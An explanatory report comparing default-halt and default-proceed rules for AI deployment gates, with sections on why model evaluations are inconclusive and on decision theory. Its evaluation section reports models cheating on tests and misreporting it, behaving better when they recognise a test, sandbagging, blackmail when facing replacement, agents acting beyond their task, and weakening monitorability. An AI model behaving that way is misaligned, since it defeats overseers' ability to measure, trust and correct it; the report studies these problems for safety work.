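# Default halt versus default proceed in the design of AI deployment gates

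## What a deployment gate is and what its default decides

A deployment gate is a point at which an AI model may move to wider use only after a decision, or after a set time without one. The decision-maker may be a company's chief executive, an internal safety committee or a government agency. The gate also needs a rule for when nobody decides or the test results are inconclusive. Under default halt, the model waits unless someone clears it, which tends to produce false holds, where a model that would have been safe is kept back. Under default proceed, the model goes ahead unless someone with the power to object does so, which tends to produce false releases, where a dangerous model is let through.

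Builders use both rules. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a page in an Australian construction firm's quality manual, distinguishes two kinds of inspection. At a hold point, the crew stops until a designated person, such as the client's representative, authorises the next step. At a witness point, that person may inspect the work, but the crew can continue even if nobody comes. In nuclear work, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires licensees to write each mandatory hold point into their documents.

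An AI model is a more awkward object than a concrete slab, because people start using it well before anyone would call it finished.

### From training to public release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. They first gather and clean data. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine it for particular uses in post-training, typically alternating between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Next they add filters, a chat interface and other software, put the system into use, and continue to monitor and update it. These stages overlap, so a gate needs to be tied to an event that people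 can recognise, such as the first use by ordinary staff or the publication of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

A company can set a gate as early as training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve company policies. Eight include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. One reason to halt during training is that a half-trained model with dangerous abilities is already worth stealing.

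The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies sometimes run models internally for a long time before the public sees them. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, write experimental code or launch training runs. Companies can also keep changing an internal system, with no release dates to serve as checkpoints. Kwon and Casper found that the legal duties of 2025 were triggered mainly by external release, which leaves this stage largely to the companies' own gates.

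In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic used such a gate for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Before opening an early version to widespread use by staff, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because of concern that the model might damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. This was Anthropic's first review of this kind.

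Anthropic then released the same model in a preview limited to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic noted that its formal safety policy had not required this restriction, so the gate at that stage depended on management's judgement.

In an ordinary public release, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights and can still tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. Nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends a separate risk analysis for open release, starting before training because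 nobody can revise the choice of training data afterwards. Passing the gate for public access does not clear a model for release of its weights. The default also matters more for open release, because nobody can reverse it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand.

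### The parts of a gate

Whatever the stage, a complete gate has six parts:

- The trigger is the event or finding that brings the gate into play. It can be a planned release, or a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law demands stronger safeguards.
- The evidence is what the decider must have in hand. It may be a set of test results or a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
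- The decider is whoever can say yes or no. In OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, this is the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates.
- The standard fixes how good the evidence must be. xAI put a number on it: before deployment, its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. Google DeepMind's policy speaks of reducing risk to "an acceptable level", which leaves more to judgement.
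- The deadline is the date by which the decision is due. Default proceed depends on one, since silence has to turn into permission at some moment.
- The default settles what happens otherwise.

Policies can cover thresholds in detail but the last parts of this list only briefly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's rules for release decisions at 75% and asked for more detail on who decides and when. Under those rules, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and then asks for further testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The rules quoted in the paper don't specify what happens if the team does nothing. A reader would infer that the model waits, because approval is the only one of the three actions that allows its release.

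Small differences in wording can reverse the default. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, has signatories go ahead only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. This is default halt, because a model is not released without that determination. Meta's policy also has a rule to halt development if the company has assessed a model as reaching the critical risk threshold and cannot reduce the risk. An unclear assessment does not trigger this rule, so on that point development proceeds by default.

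### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Courts have long had to decide under doubt, and they separate the question of which side must prove a point from the question of how firmly that side must prove it. In the glossary of the DC Courts, the local courts of Washington, D.C., the first is the burden of proof and the second is the standard of proof.

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over a fall on a broken stair. The tenant carries the burden of proof. Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* explains that the standard in most civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. If the evidence balances exactly, the tenant loses, even though the judge has no more reason to believe the landlord than the tenant. A stricter standard, such as "clear and convincing" evidence, would make the tenant's task harder, while moving the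 burden to the landlord would mean the tenant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

At a deployment gate, default halt puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the release, normally the developer, while default proceed puts it on whoever objects. The standard of proof is set separately and can offset much of the default's apparent effect. For example, a default-halt gate that accepts a page of reassuring test scores may let through more models than a default-proceed gate where reasonable suspicion is enough to block a release.

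### Four situations in which a default acts

The default's effect is clearest when a deadline passes without a decision, for example because the committee did not meet or the agency lacked staff. Nobody has judged the model, so the deadline and the default determine whether it is deployed.

A result is inconclusive when the reviewers have done their work but the results meet neither the standard for safe enough nor the standard for too dangerous. This happened in 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which was neither unconditional approval nor refusal.

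Deciders can also have enough evidence and disagree about it, in which case the decision rule determines whether the model is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where the launch team asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A committee could instead stop a release only if every member objects, so that one supporter is enough to release the model. Majority votes and a chief executive with the last word fall between those extremes.

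Evidence may also be missing because nobody produced it, for example when the developer skipped a test or an outside tester never got access to the model. Criminal courts have a rule for a similar situation. According to EBSCO's *Burden of proof*, the prosecution must bring sufficient evidence to support the charges, and the court may dismiss the case if it does not. That rule suits the courtroom partly because prosecutors can investigate, whereas someone who objects to an AI release may be unable to. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. When the developer holds nearly all the evidence, default proceed gives it little reason to run a test that might come out badly, while default halt gives it a reason to produce the missing evidence.

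One gate can have different defaults in these situations. Suppose a government agency reviews models under the following invented rules:

| Situation | Rule | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 arrives and the agency has not decided | The developer may release the model | Proceed |
| The test results are inconclusive | The model stays with its present users until better tests exist | Halt |
| The agency's reviewers disagree | The release goes ahead unless a majority objects | Proceed |
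| The developer has not submitted a required test | The 30 days do not begin | Halt |

The 30-day clock makes this gate only partly default-proceed. The boundaries between the rows would also be open to dispute, because an agency that cannot finish by day 30 has an incentive to find the file incomplete, which stops the clock, while a developer has an incentive to insist that it is complete.

### The same results at two gates

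The default alone can make a large difference, as in the hypothetical case of a model called Heron. Its developer plans a public release on 1 June. In a trial, volunteers with no training in biology plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with Heron's help and half without. The helped group scores 8 points higher out of 100. The trial is small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1-point loss to a 17-point gain.

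Two gates set the threshold at a gain of 10 points. At both, the model counts as safe enough if the whole plausible range for its gain lies below the threshold, and too dangerous if the whole range lies above it. Safety policies use "ruling out" to mean showing with enough confidence that a model lies below a capability threshold. Heron's range extends to both sides of the threshold, so the developer has not ruled out the capability, but nobody has shown that Heron lies above the threshold either.

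At the default-halt gate, Heron stays inside the company on 1 June. The developer must pay for a larger trial to release it, and has every reason to do so quickly. At the default-proceed gate, Heron is released to the public that morning. Anyone still worried that the gain exceeds 10 points must then find the money, the volunteers and enough access to the model to show it, while the public is already using Heron.

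The reviewers at both gates read the same trial results, which are compatible with a true gain of either 4 or 15 points. Default halt has produced a false hold if the gain is 4 points, and default proceed has produced a false release if it is 15.

### What a halt can consist of, and what happens in practice

Heron's developer might have options other than waiting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a cycle in which a developer that finds the risk unacceptable adds safeguards and reassesses the model, then halts deployment or recalls the model if the risk is still too high. The developer can also release gradually, restrict access, or keep the model on its own servers. A halt may therefore mean a refusal, a delay, a smaller group of users, or stronger safeguards.

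Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how a company can release the same model on different terms to different users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. A split release reduces what is lost by being cautious, because most users still get most of the model's capabilities. It also requires the company to show that the safeguards hold.

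A gate's default in practice may differ from its written one. If an executive has to approve every release but has never refused one, and the launch date is public before the review begins, staff will reasonably treat approval as a formality. A default-proceed rule can hold up releases if reviewers keep asking for more information and each request restarts the review period. Outsiders have trouble seeing either problem, especially when the deployment is internal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that far less is known about how developers decide on internal deployment than about their public releases.

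Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They want companies to name the person who owns each decision, give dates and figures, and show a stop that someone has exercised or tested under independent observation. They do not treat the number of stops as a score. The most telling figure, in their view, is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

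## Why tests of AI models often come back inconclusive

The invented trial of Heron ended with a range that crossed the threshold, and real tests of AI models often do too. A small sample is only one cause. Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, the tasks may be too easy or too unlike the real danger, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and a stronger model may be released before the study ends. Some of these problems make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

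### Too few trials

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of this result is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely, so statisticians take 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The general form is called the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

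A 1% bound on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million dangerous requests. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, while about 60 would support xAI's more lenient limit of fewer than 1 in 20.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a study has recorded no case of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The rule gives an upper limit on the frequency, not an estimate of it, so 30 clean trials give a limit of 10% whether the product is harmless or dangerous.

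A clean test result can leave people almost as uncertain as they were before. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model fails at a worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. If those rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would still give the worse one about a 43% chance.

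Tests are much more informative about common failures. If the worrying rate is 1%, 458 prompts without a failure shift the odds tenfold. But if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, does not claim that any biological or chemical danger is that rare, because those rates are largely unmeasured.

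This arithmetic assumes independent trials, but 300 rewordings of one request may succeed or fail together. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' published figures often do not fit the assumption. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper also points out that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer gives the number of trials and the rounding rule, since 4 failures in 1,000 trials round to 0% at the nearest whole percentage.

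### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools, more attempts or the removal of safety filters. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. If an attacker later elicits it, the test will have made the model look safer than it was.

Kaur's formula covers this case too. If a team's method would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the method would succeed 90% of the time against both, a failed attempt provides no information. These figures are illustrative. Testers seldom know how well their method would work on a dangerous model, so it is hard for them to judge how much a failed attempt should lower those odds.

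The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tries to narrow the gap by testing under an attacker's conditions. In one exercise of 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks, it switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and gave the models access to the open internet.

Strong elicitation has its own dangers. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been set. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October. In the meantime, a gate that depended on the paused tests would have had no result to use.

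### Tests that every new model passes

Testers can rarely measure directly whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so they use a proxy, an easier or safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. If a model fails a proxy that is clearly easier than the dangerous task, testers can rule the danger out. If it passes, they learn much less, and once every new model passes, the proxy no longer helps separate safe models from dangerous ones.

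METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the general trend in capabilities and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. Anthropic calls the range between ruling out a danger and demonstrating it a "zone of ambiguity".

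By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A pass can also be a false one. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

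| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI, whose model was under review, had supplied those scores.

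AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results. Cheating that reviewers miss makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

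A model that passes a test honestly may still do poorly at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Anyone who used the index to judge practical skill would have overrated both.

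### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes the effect of adding one line to a prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, picked the most telling change of wording from earlier experiments, and calls the result very tentative. If the result holds up, an openly announced test would make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is.

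In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its scores substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's line also told the model what the benchmark measured.

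Artificial scenarios can also exaggerate danger. Lynch worked on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch describes closing off a model's other options until the harmful one was the best remaining, but adds that the model could still have declined and accepted being replaced. Such a scenario can show that a model is capable of the behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

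Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by late 2025 that some models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. Stronger models have come out in the year since. A larger sample, the usual remedy for inconclusive results, would not solve the problem of sandbagging. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that policy shapes all its results, which limits how much any number of tests can reveal.

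Testers can look for signs of sandbagging or cheating in a model's actions and written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for AISI, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they do write. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

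Weaker monitoring makes it harder to interpret a test that finds few faults. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were visible, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) illustrates several of these difficulties. It was the largest trial of its kind when it appeared. Companies had been worrying that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. The trial tested whether the models' knowledge helped beginners do laboratory work.

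The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. Participants then worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

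The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

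"No significant difference" here means that the trial could not distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, they calculated, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other measures suggested some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis pooling the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered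 main measure.

Whether this result is inconclusive depends on the gate's capability threshold. For these models, users and tasks, the intervals rule out a tripling of novices' success, but they neither rule out a doubling nor show that AI has achieved one.

The trial may have understated what AI could do for a determined person. Participants struggled to get accurate answers about assembling DNA, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so low use alone probably does not explain any understatement. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

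Stronger models also came out during the trial. The researchers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, but most of the sessions were over by then. When the paper came out six months later, the main models tested were no longer the strongest. Anyone using the paper at a deployment gate in late 2026 has to guess how much several newer generations of models would change the result.

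### Which errors look like safety and which look like danger

| Source of uncertainty | Usual direction of error | Would more testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Either way, though a clean run looks safer if readers take it for zero risk | Yes for common failures, hardly for very rare ones |
| Weak elicitation | Safer | Only with better methods or more skilled testers |
| Easy or unrealistic proxy tests | More dangerous | Only with harder or more realistic tasks |
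| Cheating | More dangerous if it passes for success, possibly safer if every attempt counts as failure | Only with careful checking of each run |
| Test recognition | Either way | Only if the tests resemble real use more closely |
| Deliberate underperformance | Safer | Not by repetition |
| Results about older models | Safer, if newer models are stronger | Only if testers can keep up with releases |

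For the problem in the first row of the table, we can at least calculate how many people a trial would need. At the success rate of the internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial, a standard formula gives more than 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is about four times as many as took part. By the time such a trial had finished, the problem in the last row would probably apply to it.

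A larger trial can make matters worse if the problem isn't sample size. Suppose the volunteers in Heron's trial were unskilled at using the model, and the developer repeated the trial with ten times as many equally unskilled people. The range might shrink until all of it lay below the 10-point threshold. The developer would then appear to have ruled out the danger without learning any more about what a skilled user could do. An easy proxy test would push the result in the opposite direction from weak elicitation, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

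Most of the remedies in the table need skilled people and time. AISI warns that faster releases may put so much pressure on outside testers that they can't do the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

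## What decision theory says about the default when tests are noisy

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, treats a deployment gate as a choice between two possible mistakes. A false release makes a dangerous model available, which causes harm H. A false hold withholds a safe model, which deprives people of benefits D. A noisy test changes the odds that the model is dangerous but leaves some uncertainty.

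### The cutoff for release

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Releasing it has an expected loss of p × H. Holding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D, because a hold costs something only if the model was safe. Release is the better choice when p × H is smaller than (1 − p) × D. Solving for p gives the rule:

Release only if p < D / (D + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a false release is 99 times as bad as a false hold, the cutoff is 1%. Only the ratio H/D matters, so a committee that cannot measure how bad either mistake is can use the rule if it knows how many safe models it would hold back to stop one dangerous one.

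Suppose that 5% of models of some kind are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. The test comes back clean for 100 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the safe ones, so a model with a clean result has a 100 in 8,650 (1.16%) chance of being dangerous. With H/D at 99, this is just above the cutoff, so the decider should hold the model even though its only test came back clean.

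If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, it comes back clean for 20 of those 100 dangerous models and 7,695 of the safe ones. After two clean results, the probability of danger is 0.26%, and the decider should release the model.

### Why an ideal decider gets the same answer under either default

The default does not enter this calculation. An ideal decider releases the same models under either default, by clearing every model below the cutoff under default halt or objecting to every model above it under default proceed. The default would change the outcome only for a model exactly at the cutoff, where releasing it and holding it back have the same expected loss.

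Real gates depart from this ideal in several ways:

- Nobody decides, so the default takes effect without anyone estimating p.
- Deciding has a price. An objector may have to gather evidence, go to court or anger colleagues, and may let a bad release pass to avoid this.
- The decider's own losses differ from H and D. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that approving a bad drug brings regulators public blame, while delaying a good one usually attracts little attention. A regulator who fears blame acts as if H/D were higher than it is. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may act as if it were lower.
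- A fixed standard of proof replaces the calculation. The default then settles the inconclusive results without anyone comparing H with D.
- Developers respond to the default, which changes the models they submit and the tests they run.
- People tend to stay with whatever option is the default.

### A thousand models under each default

To see the effect of a fixed standard, suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Of the dangerous models, 40% fail the test, 50% get an inconclusive result and 10% pass. Of the safe models, 2% fail, 38% get an inconclusive result and 60% pass.

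| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Inconclusive | 25 | 361 | 6.5% |
| Pass | 5 | 570 | 0.9% |

Both gates stop models that fail and release models that pass, so they differ only in how they treat the 386 models with inconclusive results. Default halt holds all 386, and overall it releases 5 dangerous models and holds 380 safe ones. Default proceed releases all 386, which raises the number of dangerous models released to 30 and lowers the number of safe models held to 19.

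Default halt therefore prevents 25 false releases but causes 361 extra false holds. It has the lower total loss only if 25 × H is greater than 361 × D, which means H/D must exceed about 14.4. The cutoff formula gives the same result, since at a ratio of 14.4 the cutoff is 6.5%, which is the share of dangerous models among the inconclusive results.

When H/D is 99, the total loss is 875D under default halt and 2,989D under default proceed. When H/D is 10, default proceed has the lower loss, at 319D compared with 430D for default halt. When H/D is above 114, neither gate is strict enough, because the decider should hold even the models that pass.

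The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous and the test performed as before, halting would be the better default only above a ratio of about 75. If 200 were dangerous, it would be better above about 3. Two people who agree about the test and how bad each kind of error is could still disagree about the default because they have different priors (estimates of the danger before any testing).

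### What another test is worth

Another option after an inconclusive result is to test further. More testing is worthwhile when it could change the decision, and its value is the reduction in expected loss.

For the model with one clean result, a 1.16% chance of danger and an H/D of 99, holding now has an expected loss of 0.99 × D. If the developer instead runs the second test and releases the model only if the result is clean, the expected loss is 0.23 × D from a missed danger and 0.10 × D from a false alarm, or 0.33 × D in total. The second test is therefore worth running if its expense and the loss from the delay total less than 0.66 × D.

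By the same method, a third test after two clean results is worth about 0.11 × D. A single fourth test after three clean results is worth nothing, because even if it flagged the model, the probability of danger would rise only to 0.46% and the decider would still release it.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general rule for when to stop testing and decide. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) restates it with two thresholds for the probability that a product is good. The decider approves once the probability reaches the upper threshold, rejects once it falls to the lower one, and keeps testing in between. Under Wald's rule, an inconclusive result is a reason to continue as long as the next test is worth the resources it takes. A gate's default applies when testing stops before the probability reaches either threshold.

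### Releases that nobody can undo

Waiting has additional value when a release is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more. Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, never releasing a safe model causes a loss of 10, and delaying a safe model by six months causes a loss of 1. The model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and in six months everyone will know whether it is.

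| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 5 |
| Never release | 9.5 |
| Wait six months, then decide | 0.95 |
| Release now, and withdraw a dangerous model after six months, when it has done 10 in harm | 0.5 |

Someone who compares only the first two rows would release at once. Waiting is much better than either option because it keeps both open until the facts are known. But if the developer can withdraw the model in time, releasing now is better still. If waiting would reveal nothing new, it would only add to the losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that waiting gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance.

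*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The benefit of keeping the choice open until better information arrives became known as quasi-option value. In the table it is 4.05, the difference between waiting and the better of the two final choices. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) adds that irreversibility does not always make waiting right, since the benefits of acting now may exceed the value of the information.

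Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish between information that arrives independently of the project and information that only the project can produce. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But it may need only a few exploratory wells, and scientists can usually study the environmental risks without drilling. For an AI model, the equivalent of an exploratory well would be a small release that the developer can still withdraw.

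Halting and proceeding can both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that "irreversible" is poorly defined, because time runs only one way and so any loss is in a sense irreversible. Patients who miss a treatment during a six-month hold do not get those months back. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* that regulators may discover and correct a false approval by watching a drug in use, but a false refusal may be permanent, because use of the drug stops and no new data appear. This is a reason to keep testing a model that the gate has held. It is a weaker reason to release a model whose weights nobody can recall, since nobody could correct that mistake after discovering it.

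### Harm that would happen anyway

So far H has stood for all the harm that people do with a dangerous model, but some of them might have done the same harm with another model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what other available models already pose. If a share r of the harm would happen anyway, the decider should replace H with (1 − r) × H, and the cutoff becomes D / (D + (1 − r) × H).

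A modest r can change the decision. The model with one clean result stood at 1.16%, just above the 1% cutoff. If more than about 14% of the harm would happen anyway, the cutoff rises above 1.16% and the decider should release the model. In the comparison of 1,000 models with H/D at 99, default proceed becomes the better rule once r exceeds about 85%.

The same correction applies to D, since people who would benefit from the model may have alternatives too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly different groups find a substitute for a withheld model. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average, and defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, take about 1.4 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If all the harm came from these attackers and all the benefit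 went to these defenders, H would shrink by 61% and D by 50%, and a ratio of 99 would fall to about 77. Correcting only H would lower it to 38, making the release look much safer than it is.

Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who would not steal a model or pay an intermediary for access but might misuse one that is free to download. For them r is close to zero. A single r for all the harm therefore doesn't show which people the release would newly enable. Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, comes out best for some values.

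Treating other companies' releases as given also creates a problem. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each point to the other's model, set r close to 1 and release, and neither would count the harm in its calculation.

When attackers and defenders compete, who gets a model first may matter as much as whether it is released. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that company safety frameworks cover only whether to deploy a model, not when. In their model of a race to find software flaws, giving both sides a new AI system at once does not help the defenders, who must write, test and distribute a patch while the attackers need only a working exploit. Giving it to the defenders first does help, and the developer weighs this gain against the downsides of delaying the public release. They took their estimates of how much AI helps each side from a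 panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Under Commey's conditions, such a head start succeeds only if defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. With a three-month head start, a typical defender has about a 57% chance of success if defenders need three months on average and attackers take Commey's baseline time. Extending the head start to six months raises the chance to 74%. No extension can raise it above 81%, because some attackers will find a substitute first.

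### Several gates in a row

A model may have to pass one gate for internal use, another for a limited preview and a third for public release. Requiring it to pass all of them reduces false releases and adds to false holds. In the group of 1,000 models, the totals depend on the default and on whether each gate has an independent test:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released, out of 50 | Safe models held, out of 950 |
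|---|---|---|
| One default-halt gate | 5 | 380 |
| One default-proceed gate | 30 | 19 |
| Three default-halt gates, independent tests | 0.05 | 745 |
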